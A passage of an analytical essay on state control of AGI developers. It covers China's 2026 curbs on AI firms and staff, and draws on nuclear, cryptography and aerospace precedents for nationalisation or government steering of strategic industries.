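In April 2026 officials were also reportedly telling ByteDance and the AI developers Moonshot and StepFun not to accept American investment without approval. A month later The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed permission to travel abroad. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies, but extending them to private firms was unusual. Some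 engineers at these firms had previously only had to report their travel plans. The authorities were selecting people by their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer.

In September the requirement began to cover the spouses and children of some executives, even for short holidays. New State Council rules on entry and exit, which took effect on 15 September, explicitly allow officials to stop people from leaving if they might endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026).

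Some of this is direction by the party-state, which now issues binding orders on who may see or buy Chinese technology. The accounts rely heavily on anonymous sources, but they agree with one another, and the Manus order was public. They suggest that the assumption of party-state control was closer to the truth in 2026 than when people first relied on it. If the party-state had already controlled these companies completely, it would not have needed new rules to keep their engineers in China.

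### What officials did not know or could not supply

In September 2026 Anthropic published a report alleging that seven Chinese AI companies had misused its Claude models. It claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed their own users' requests to Claude. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* puts the alleged exchanges at more than 23 million for Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million for DeepSeek over 14 days in July. Some of the exchanges allegedly included data from a city police bureau and footage from cameras near army facilities.

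The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, reportedly summoned all seven companies before concentrating on these two. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* reports that the regulator sent officials to their offices to interview executives and staff because it feared that military, police and corporate secrets had reached the United States. *La Cina indaga su DeepSeek e Moonshot* (Bai, 2026) reports that the authorities had not decided on any penalty by 24 September.

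Anthropic competes with these companies, so its claims warrant some caution, but the regulator's response is informative even if the claims are exaggerated. Officials could enter either company's offices and question anyone, yet they apparently did not know whether two of the country's leading AI developers had been sending police data to an American company. They seem to have started looking after a foreign competitor published a report. Such a government could punish a laboratory the next day, but it might well be late to notice that the laboratory was close to AGI.

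The performance of Chinese chips limited what official pressure could achieve. In 2025, when officials wanted to cut imports of American chips, DeepSeek tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies while developing a new model. The results were not good enough, so it used allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips for some of the training, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. The model that followed in April 2026 could use Huawei chips to answer users' questions, but two people in the chip industry said DeepSeek had still trained it on Nvidia chips, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*.

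TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper's November report that DeepSeek would train its next model, V5, on Huawei chips. If officials insisted on this against the engineers' advice, they would be directing frontier research itself, which the earlier evidence does not show them doing. But DeepSeek might make the same choice because Huawei's chips had improved or because Nvidia's had become too hard to get, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether officials had forced it.

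## The nuclear precedent: a state monopoly

Forecasts about governments and AGI rest mostly on argument, because no government has yet had to decide whether to take over a developer that was about to build it. The most obvious historical precedent is nuclear weapons. At the start of 1939 the American government had no part in research on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms. In August 1946 Congress gave a federal commission ownership of the country's fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) and of the plants that made it. The government had paid for nearly everything it came to own, so the case is less like a takeover than it first appears, and weaker evidence that a state will seize a decisive weapon.

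### From Szilard's idea to the army's project

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany for London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. If each atomic reaction set off more than one other, the energy released would grow exponentially, and he soon saw that this might make a bomb possible. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the Admiralty in 1936, after learning that he could keep it secret only by assigning it to part of the British government. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) finds that the patent had very few strategic consequences. The British state legally owned a key idea behind the bomb more than two years before fission was discovered, but the patent was of little use to it without a programme to develop the idea.

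Katja Grace, who ran the reading group on Bostrom's book, studied Szilard as a possible example of someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her study, it is unclear whether he meant his patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, but the patent did neither.

Szilard had more success in persuading colleagues to withhold their papers. In March 1939 he, Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller met in New York to decide whether to publish work on the chain reaction. Fermi favoured publishing but accepted being outvoted. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to hold back its results and published two articles that spring. A week after the second, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and their war office started a nuclear project. Szilard later persuaded Fermi to withhold his results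 on graphite, which probably left the Germans relying on a vulnerable supply of heavy water from Norway. Scientists were restricting nuclear information before the American government had any system for doing so.

Szilard also got Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, warning that a bomb might be feasible. The letter prompted Roosevelt to set up an advisory committee on uranium, but according to Grace's study, the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of work on the bomb. This casts doubt on the usual account, repeated in Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

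Ord describes the early American effort as a badly run committee with little money. In 1941 Britain sent it the MAUD report, which argued that a bomb was practical. The chairman, Lyman Briggs, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working for the British, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told the American physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and the two pressed the case in Washington. Roosevelt approved a larger programme in October 1941. Ord dates the government's major commitment, a sudden change by his figures, from September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the project got a top priority rating.

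| Period | Government commitment | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| January to October 1939 | None | None to speak of |
| October 1939 to September 1942 | Minor | $15 million |
| September 1942 to August 1945 | Major | About $1.8 billion |

The delay between warning and state control depends on the starting point. The major commitment came nine years after Szilard's idea, more than three and a half years after the news of fission, and 37 months after Einstein's letter. Congress made the monopoly permanent one day short of seven years after the letter. These delays fit poorly with Bostrom's word "promptly". Although Roosevelt had Einstein's warning and Europe was at war, his government spent only as much in three years as it would later spend in about nine days.

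All five major powers in the war had some sort of nuclear programme, but only the United States made a major commitment before anyone had shown that a bomb would work. The Soviet Union scaled up its programme immediately after Hiroshima proved that it did. If AGI follows this pattern, governments may set up committees in response to scientific opinion but wait for a public demonstration before they start to build.

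Governments may also commit based on bad estimates. The MAUD report estimated that a plant that could make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than 40 times as much.

### What the state bought

By June 1944, contractors on the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, almost one in every thousand Americans. DuPont, the chemical company, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State. It remained a private company and kept its other businesses, but the government owned the plant and decided what it produced. DuPont lost far less control than a seized AI developer would, because the government directed only one part of its business.

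The American programme cost $1.83 billion up to the end of the war, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. Spending peaked in 1944 at roughly 0.4% of GDP. Two thirds of the money went on construction and only 8% on scientific work. The state's main contribution was an industrial effort that no company would have paid for.

That would be much less true of AGI. Belfield (2022) calculated in *Are you really in a race?* that 0.4% of American GDP would be about $84 billion a year. Frontier AI companies now raise so much money that a government project on that scale might not outspend the companies it was meant to overtake.

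### The Acts of 1946 and 1954

Congress considered two bills on who should control atomic energy after the war. The army backed the May-Johnson bill of October 1945. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December that put civilians in charge. According to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, his bill at first called for releasing nuclear information "with the utmost liberality" that foreign and domestic policy allowed. By the time the bill reached President Truman on 1 August 1946, a section on controlling information had replaced that provision. The discovery of a Soviet spy ring early that year probably contributed to the change.

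The Act gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material in the country and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Nobody else could possess or transfer the material without the Commission's permission, and Congress restated this ban in 1951.

Congress also barred new patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones in return for "just compensation". An inventor could still patent something with both military and civilian uses, but the patent gave no rights over its use in weapons or in producing fissile material. This was the closest the Act came to taking private inventors' property, and it shows that a legislature can take property without much delay when few people own anything valuable.

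The Act's rule on information was more unusual. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons and on producing fissile material, which the Act called "restricted data". Lawyers later called such information "born secret", because it was secret from the moment it existed, whoever had produced it. Even a bomb design that a physicist at a private university worked out on her own would be a state secret. If Congress passed a similar rule for AGI, the government could direct a company's laboratory without seizing it. The company's engineers, for example, might be legally barred from discussing their own new training method with a colleague who lacked a clearance.

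The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which became law on 30 August that year, gave part of the field back to private industry. Companies could own and run reactors with a licence from the Commission, but the government kept ownership of the fissile fuel for another ten years. The rules on making and holding weapons changed little, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

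Congress could therefore open the civilian nuclear business while keeping the military one closed, because power stations and bombs are separate products. AGI would be much harder to divide this way, since the same model might write software for a bank and plan a cyberattack. Even nuclear technology was harder to divide than some American planners hoped in 1946. They counted on "denatured" fuel that nobody could use for weapons, but making such fuel turned out to be technically impossible.

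### Lessons that AI strategists drew

Belfield used the case to warn against a state project for AGI. In his account, scientists advocated and joined the Manhattan Project because they believed they were racing Hitler, but Germany decided against a comparable effort in June 1942. He also cited the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. A new estimate in 1961 put the number at four. He feared that AI researchers would one day persuade Washington to start a similar crash program because they wrongly believed that China had one. Two years later, Aschenbrenner's essay made roughly the kind of argument Belfield had in mind.

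Belfield thinks it reasonable to assume that the United States would not have sprinted to build the bomb if scientists had not pressed for it. Grace's findings make Einstein's letter a poor example of this pressure, but Oliphant and Lawrence are good ones. Readers made two fair objections. One reader thought that Belfield was judging with hindsight, since a Nazi bomb was a real possibility in 1941. Belfield had already conceded that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew, and Ord also considers the race reasonable. Another reader pointed out that Belfield had chosen two cases in which people overestimated a rival and only briefly mentioned cases in which they underestimated one. For instance, American analysts thought the Soviets would need a decade to build a bomb, but the Soviets did it in four years. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale and made no claim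 about which mistake is more common.

The case also suggests that a state project is hard to stop. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the project's Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was the only scientist to resign after learning in late 1944 that there was no German programme to deter. A government that took over an AI company because of a foreign threat might well keep it after the threat had gone.

Ord's evidence on spying weakens Aschenbrenner's security argument for a government project. Soviet agents obtained a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, about when American scientists first saw it. They later got detailed designs from Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist whom Britain had sent to Los Alamos. Ord guesses that even an AI group with security as tight as Los Alamos's would lose key ideas within two months to two years. He acknowledges that the Soviets were unusual in having many communist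 sympathisers abroad to help them, and the other powers seem to have spied rather little. Still, the Soviet case shows that a state takeover would not guarantee security.

Fuchs was at Los Alamos because Britain and the United States had effectively merged their programmes. Ord thinks the Americans would probably not have had a bomb during the war without British help, and that similar mergers might be useful in other races. But he was writing about allied governments, neither of which had to force a company to take part.

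Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the attempt to replace national monopolies with international control. In March 1946 a group of American experts proposed that a United Nations authority should own the world's mines, refineries and dangerous nuclear plants. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version that June. His Baruch Plan removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and required a survey of Soviet resources before the Americans gave up much. It also handed mining and refining back to private companies, perhaps because Baruch wanted to protect the industry's independence. The Soviets answered with a plan that required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

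Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that proposals that normally seem naive or extreme can become official policy if the technology is disruptive enough and international politics seem to be in crisis. The same could be true of seizing an AI company, so the idea's current unpopularity in Washington is not strong evidence that it will never happen. They also found that policymakers mostly muddled through, with poor information and short-term aims. A takeover of AGI might therefore be a series of improvised measures.

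The failure of the Baruch Plan also shows that a monopoly was much easier to set up within one country than across several. Truman signed the domestic Act while the international talks continued. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies the plan to superintelligence, suggests that a single powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. One failed negotiation at the start of the Cold War can't establish this, but an American government that took over every AI developer in the United States would still have to deal with the Chinese ones.

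### Whether the analogy holds for AGI

The analogy is weakest when it comes to who had the expertise. When Groves took charge, no company had a bomb project for him to seize. The scarcest experts were academic physicists, many of them refugees from Hitler, and most were willing to work for the government because they feared Germany. The leading AI researchers already have employers, often own shares in them, and may not agree that there is an emergency. Zaidi and Dafoe list as a main difference between the two technologies that states paid for and controlled nuclear technology from its earliest decades, whereas private companies were developing most AI and seemed likely to continue regardless of what governments did.

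The comparison is closer for materials. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. This slowed the Soviets but could not have worked for long, because low-grade ore is plentiful. A government could probably also control who uses advanced chips and large data centres on its own territory. However, a thief could copy a stolen model as often as he liked, which is impossible with stolen uranium. Owning every data centre in the country would therefore not give a state the same control over AGI that owning fissile material gave it over bombs.

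There was almost no civilian nuclear market in 1946. Congress declared in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that the effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined". There were no nuclear power stations or customers, and few investors stood to lose money. AI was already a major commercial technology when Zaidi and Dafoe were writing in 2021. Congress closed the nuclear field before an industry had formed and let companies in once it wanted one, but with AGI it would have to push out existing companies.

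The war explains much of the size of the Manhattan Project, which cost about as much as nine days of American war spending, but it explains less of the monopoly. Congress passed the Act in peacetime, eleven months after Japan formally surrendered, so a state can exclude private owners from a dangerous technology without being at war. But Congress was only keeping control of something the army already had, which is much easier than taking it from someone else.

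The nuclear case is strong evidence that a rich and determined state can build a monopoly quickly. The American government took three years to go from serious commitment to a working bomb, and one more to put the monopoly into law. But the case provides very little evidence that a state could absorb an existing global industry. An official sent to take over Merrow would face shareholders, paying customers, foreign offices and engineers with other job offers, none of which Groves faced when he took charge of the bomb project.

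## The cryptography precedent: control that eroded

American officials wanted to guard cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, about as closely as bomb designs, and they largely failed. Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious research on codes. In the United States, most of this work took place at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. By 2000, anyone could download strong encryption, and American companies could sell it abroad. Cryptography resembles AI more closely than the bomb does in that much of it is information that companies want to sell.

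### How public-key cryptography broke the monopoly

In older ciphers the sender and the recipient use the same secret key, so they have to exchange it safely before their first message. An army can deliver the key by courier, but a shop can't do that for a million strangers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers at Stanford, published a way around the problem. Each user has two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key will unlock it.

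Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT soon turned the idea into a working system called RSA. Suppose the recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with a second number, here also 3. To send the message "4", a stranger raises 4 to the third power, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient uses the two primes to work out a private number, here 7. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. An eavesdropper can easily split 33 into 3 and 11, but nobody has published a practical way to do this on ordinary computers when the product is many hundreds of digits long.

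According to the NSA's internal history, the agency regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, although the two had found it without access to secret work. British government mathematicians had discovered much the same ideas a few years earlier and kept them secret, but this did not stop outsiders from finding them again.

The agency had reasons to worry. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers it couldn't break, or notice the weaknesses in the ones they had. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, adds that some American code machines then in use dated from soon after the Second World War, so new published theory could shorten their working lives. The main attempts to regain control were these:

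| Period | Tool | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | A letter warning about export law | Speakers at a conference | They spoke, and nobody prosecuted them |
| 1978 | Secrecy orders on patent applications | Two sets of private inventors | The government lifted both within months |
| 1980s | Voluntary review before publication | Academic researchers | Many cooperated, and the NSA rarely objected |
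| 1970s to 2000 | Export licences | Companies selling strong encryption | Weaker products for years, then much looser rules |
| 1993 to 1996 | The Clipper chip and its successor | Makers and users of phones and computers | Very few buyers |
| 1995 to 1999 | Export rules applied to published code | Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician | He won twice, but without a final ruling |

### Research and publication

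In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers from his home address, warning that papers on encryption at its October conference might break the law on arms exports. The organisers went ahead, though some students let their supervisors present their papers so that the universities' lawyers would support them. Leung describes the letter as part of an NSA campaign, but a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own, so the letter is doubtful evidence of what the state wanted. The threat was also legally weak, since Justice Department lawyers advised the White House in May 1978 that using the arms export rules to stop private scientists from disclosing their ideas was unconstitutional.

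The NSA also tried to influence research funding. In April 1977 two of its officials suggested to the National Science Foundation, the main funder of public research on codes, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations, reports that the foundation's lawyers had already looked for such a rule and found none that covered research. The foundation let the NSA comment on grant proposals but would not accept secret objections. In August 1980 the foundation told Adleman it would not fund part of his project, because the NSA wanted to pay for that part itself. Adleman refused the NSA's money, fearing that the agency might later classify his work, and the foundation approved his grant in December.

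Secrecy orders had more force, because a 1951 law let defence agencies suppress inventions through the Patent Office. One order covered an encryption device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, who faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed it. Another covered a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle planned to sell. The inventors in both cases protested publicly, and the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October. Bremer (1978), in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, writes that the applicants in the Wisconsin case never used the formal procedure for challenging the order. Pressure from the university's administration apparently got it lifted.

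Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error because the material was already in print. He had personally approved the Nicolai order after his reviewers disagreed, preferring to "err on the side of national security". He then required a board of senior staff to approve any new order. By 1980 the NSA had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s, when governments employed most of the experts. The NSA had kept control of those six inventions for more than forty years but lost control of Davida's invention in about two months.

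Inman wanted powers like those Congress had given the Atomic Energy Commission over nuclear information. Congress did not grant them, and the House Committee on Government Operations found no evidence that private ideas in cryptography were "born classified".

The NSA settled for voluntary review of cryptography papers. A study group of academics, university administrators and the agency's own lawyer had rejected compulsory review and recommended the voluntary system, with only Davida dissenting. An author who disagreed with the NSA could appeal to a panel of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser, and could ignore the result. By 1982 the agency had seen about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, both of which it resolved with their authors. Wallerstein notes that the NSA still feared a "blockbuster" paper would slip through.

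In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the company's researchers. Xerox agreed without being ordered to, but the arrangement failed because one of the paper's reviewers, who was outside the company, objected and a copy appeared on the internet. The NSA then withdrew its request.

### Export limits and the Clipper chip

Companies were a more practical target for government control because they needed licences to sell strong encryption abroad. A cipher's strength depends partly on the length of its key, since each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. In the 1990s companies could usually export products with 40-bit keys, while DES, the government's own standard for unclassified data, used 56 bits. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about 18 hours to try every DES key and roughly ten billion billion years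 to try every 128-bit key.

DES shows how much influence the NSA had over early commercial products. IBM designed it, and the NSA persuaded the company that a shorter key than originally planned would be enough. A Senate committee found that the NSA had not tampered with the design, though many outsiders believed the agency had wanted a cipher it could break. In 1998 a civil liberties group broke DES with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

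The export limits also weakened encryption inside the United States, because many companies did not want to make two versions of a product and sold the weak one everywhere. The FBI conceded that the controls might have slowed the spread of encryption at home. Studies estimated that American companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to foreign competitors, and by the mid-1990s foreign firms offered 210 encryption products, compared with 288 from American firms. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) opposed strict controls.

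Individuals could get round the export rules more easily than companies could. The programmer Philip Zimmermann released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy in 1991, and volunteers in Amsterdam, Auckland and elsewhere helped to improve it. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years over a possible export violation before dropping the case in 1996.

The Clinton administration's answer was the Clipper chip, which it announced in April 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls with a stronger cipher than companies could then export, but the government kept a way in:

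1. The manufacturer gave each chip its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it.
2. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short extra message that contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key.
3. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves, recover the key for the call and listen.

The scheme was voluntary, so the government encouraged adoption by relaxing export rules for products with the chip, and the Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 devices. Other buyers took fewer than 8,000. Companies did not think foreigners would buy a product that American police could listen to, and all but two of the 320 public comments on the proposal were negative. Even the Department of Energy objected. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found that a user could forge the extra message. The receiving chip checked it with a code that had only 65,536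 possible values, so trial and error would soon produce a fake that passed.

A second scheme in 1996 replaced the government agencies with private key-holders, whom a warrant could compel to hand over keys. It attracted hardly more interest than the first. The government only encouraged companies to adopt the chip, and nearly all of them declined.

Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption algorithm and a program that used it, but the government told him he needed an export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that computer code was speech and that requiring a licence was an unconstitutional restraint on it. A federal district court agreed, as did a panel of appeal judges in 1999. The full appeals court then decided to rehear the case, which set aside the panel's ruling, but the government loosened the export rules before the court could decide. The case therefore left a weaker precedent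 than people often assume, though the risk of losing may well have encouraged the government to loosen them.

The administration began to relax the controls in 1998. In January 2000 it let companies export most retail encryption products of any key length after a technical review. It kept some restrictions, such as those on embargoed countries, but gave up the general attempt to keep strong encryption inside the United States.

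### Covert influence after 2000

In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, showed that the agency had not accepted this defeat. Under a programme called Bullrun, it worked to get round the encryption that protected ordinary internet traffic by inserting weaknesses into commercial products and trying to influence technical standards.

One weakness was in the random numbers that encryption programs use to make keys. Someone who can predict these numbers can work out the keys without breaking the cipher. The NSA promoted a standard for generating them that two Microsoft researchers had shown in 2007 could contain a back door. Reuters reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make this generator the default in one of its products.

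The government also forced companies to hand over data. It reportedly threatened Yahoo with a fine of $250,000 a day if the company did not join Prism, a programme for collecting users' communications. In 2005 the state had more control than its export rules suggested. Published laws may likewise understate a government's control over AI companies.

But covert influence depended on secrecy. After the leaks, Google, Apple and others strengthened their encryption. In 2016 Apple fought a court order requiring it to help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone, and the FBI withdrew its request after finding another way to unlock the phone.

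### Why the state lost formal control

Leung argues that the US government lost formal control because commercial demand had outgrown government purchases and the knowledge had already spread. Banks, businesses and individuals made up a growing share of the market, so companies had little reason to design products around the NSA's wishes. The agency also came to need what those companies made. In 2003 it approved the use of a public cipher, designed by Belgians, to protect classified American information, and it later paid $25 million to license a company's patents. A 2016 survey found 865 encryption products in 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States.

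This seems right, but it leaves out how divided the government was. The NSA and FBI wanted strict limits, while some members of Congress, and eventually the White House, wanted American companies to win foreign customers. Leung documents these splits well, though her model treats the state as a single actor. A government that agreed on the danger might have kept the limits in place longer. Even a divided one kept strict export limits for more than two decades, much longer than most forecasts expect takeoff to last.

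### Spreading software and guarded computing power

AI papers and programs spread much as cryptography did, and review before publication would probably work less well for AI than it did for cryptography. The NSA dealt with a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and it understood the subject as well as they did. AI researchers publish many thousands of papers a year, and few officials could pick out the dangerous ones.

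Published model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, are also hard to withdraw. When Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in early 2023, someone posted them online within about a week. A government that tried to withdraw them would have faced the same problem as the NSA did with Merkle's paper, because copies were already circulating.

Theft aside, unpublished model weights are easier to keep secret than cryptographic research was, because the company already wants to keep them from competitors. Academics in the 1970s fought the NSA because they wanted to publish, whereas a government that asked a leading AI company for secrecy would be asking the company to do more of what it already does.

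The comparison with cryptography is weakest for large training clusters. Anyone who downloaded Zimmermann's program could run it on a home computer, but someone who learns how to train a frontier model still needs a huge data centre, which officials can find, inspect and cut off from the grid.

This advantage may shrink with time. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train today and better methods halve that number each year, training it would take fewer than 800 chips after seven years, and officials would have far more sites to watch. But by then the leading companies would be using their large clusters to train much stronger models, so officials could still find them.

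The cryptography case supports Leung's view that the state will steer private firms without owning them, and also the more sceptical view that governments often can't control a technology made mostly of information. It counts somewhat against Bostrom's forecast of prompt nationalization, since the government never took over the companies that sold cryptography, even though a powerful agency thought it threatened national security.

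The cryptography precedent does not settle the question of AGI takeover, because owning the encryption companies would have achieved so little. If the US government had bought every American one in 1993, Zimmermann's program would still have been on computers around the world. A government that seized the leading AI company before the release of its best model could gain something nobody else had. The stakes were also lower in cryptography, where the NSA feared losing some of its intelligence, not that a company or a rival would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and it could use covert methods when the law failed. If AGI did confer such an advantage, a government might need to hold the leading project for only a year or two, and the slow erosion of control that defeated the NSA might come too late to matter.

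## The aerospace precedent, and how often governments controlled major inventions

The American government controlled aerospace more tightly than cryptography, though it owned very few of the companies. It paid for much of the early research, bought a large share of what the companies made, and decided which foreigners could buy the rest. If a state controls AGI developers without owning them, the arrangement may look much like this one.

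### Sputnik and the contractors

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The same type of rocket had flown as the first intercontinental missile six weeks earlier, so the launch alarmed the American military as well as embarrassing the country. In 1958 the US government set up the research agency now called DARPA and, on 1 October, opened NASA, the civilian space agency. NASA was built by merging organisations that already belonged to the state. It took over an aeronautics agency with 8,000 employees and three large laboratories, and soon absorbed the army's ballistic missile agency.

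Officials had plenty of warning before Sputnik. Leung recounts that RAND, which advised the air force, predicted in 1946 that a satellite would cause a worldwide shock comparable to that of the atomic bomb. By 1955 the National Security Council suspected that the Soviets would launch one within a few years. The government was already paying for missiles and satellites, but the big expansion came only after Sputnik. This supports Aschenbrenner's expectation that a frightening public event would move Washington more than expert opinion does. But the government responded to Sputnik by spending more and reorganising its own agencies, and it left the companies in private hands.

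Sixteen companies dominated the American missile industry in 1959, and the six largest were established aircraft makers. These firms had built weapons for the government in both world wars. The government had little reason to buy these companies because they were unlikely to resist its orders.

Communications satellites are a closer parallel to AGI, because private companies were ahead of the government. AT&T, Hughes Aircraft and RCA developed much of the technology with their own money, and in 1959 the big telecommunications companies spent more on space research than NASA did. The US government wanted a global satellite network under American leadership, partly to tie non-aligned countries to the United States. In 1962 Congress considered three bills, including one that would have given the system to the existing telecommunications companies and another that would have given it to the state.

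Congress passed the third, a compromise that created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a profit-making company with public and private shareholders. COMSAT had to accept the president's supervision and take guidance from the State Department on foreign policy. In return, it got an effective monopoly on American participation in international satellite communications, and NASA launched its satellites at cost. By 1970, more than 60 countries had joined the consortium in which COMSAT represented the United States.

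COMSAT shows that a government in a technology race can direct a strategic business without seizing the leading companies. AT&T and Hughes stayed independent, though they lost the chance to run the international satellite system. The precedent is weaker for a technology that could overthrow a government, because nobody thought communications satellites posed that risk.

The government came closer to a monopoly in rocket launches. When NASA's Space Shuttle began flying, the law made it the only provider of American civilian launches, and private rocket makers had to wind down. The loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986 and two other launch failures that year grounded the fleet. In December President Reagan ended the monopoly and invited private companies back.

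A single national AGI project would have the same weakness. If it had to stop after an accident, there might be no other American developer to carry on. People who want a pause might welcome this, but officials who fear a foreign rival would not.

### The dinner and the mergers

The government ordered less after the Cold War ended. At a Pentagon dinner in 1993, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told the heads of the largest contractors to expect mergers, because the budget would no longer support them all. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, called the dinner the "Last Supper". His company merged with Lockheed two years later.

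The number of prime contractors in aerospace and defence, the companies that deal directly with the Pentagon, fell from 51 to 5, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). The five are Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. The report also counts American suppliers in ten categories of weapon, and the table shows six of these categories, with totals for all ten in the last row. A company that makes both missiles and aircraft counts once in each category.

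| | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Launch rockets | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **All ten categories** | 62 | 31 | 25 |

Half the entries disappeared in eight years. This consolidation is the closest American precedent for a state merging private companies, and it shows that a government can shrink a private industry quickly without owning any of it. But the companies chose their own partners and ended up as five competitors, whereas most writers imagine a merger of AGI developers that would leave one project.

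It is also hard to tell how much the dinner mattered. The counts begin three years before it, and falling orders would probably have forced many mergers anyway, so Perry may have told executives little more than they could already infer from their biggest customer's budget. The Department of Defense cites a study in which mergers and acquisitions in the industry averaged $10 billion to $11 billion a year when defence spending was falling, compared with $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after September 2001.

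The method would work badly on AI companies today because they do not depend on the government as a customer. A Pentagon official who invited their chief executives to a similar dinner would need leverage from a law, a very large contract or a crisis among their investors.

Officials later regretted how far the mergers had gone. By 2022 the Department of Defense wanted closer scrutiny of further mergers. That February Lockheed Martin dropped its plan to merge with Aerojet Rocketdyne after the Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it, as the Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake* reports. (The foundation, a conservative think tank, considers the government's new activism misguided.) The department acknowledged that studies had not found a strong link between consolidation and higher prices. Besides prices, it worried about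 weaker incentives to innovate and fragile supplies.

Merging AI developers would also prevent a government official who doubted Merrow's managers from checking their claims against those of rival companies.

### Satellites as munitions

By 1996 the space industry earned 53% of its revenue from commercial customers and 47% from governments. American satellite companies wanted to use Chinese rockets, and for a while they succeeded in influencing policy. In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed sanctions on China over missile technology, which halted several large contracts. The companies lobbied hard and won a number of exemptions within five months. The government lifted the sanctions in October 1994, and two months later Clinton put the chief executive of Hughes in charge of his Export Council. In 1996 he moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to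 the more business-friendly Commerce Department.

A scandal then undid most of this. A Chinese rocket carrying an American satellite had exploded in February 1996, and two American firms, Loral and Hughes, had shared findings about the cause with Chinese counterparts. Critics said this could help China build more accurate missiles. After the press reported a Justice Department investigation in April 1998, Congress returned control of satellite exports to the State Department, which from 1999 treated satellites and their components as munitions, whoever the buyer was.

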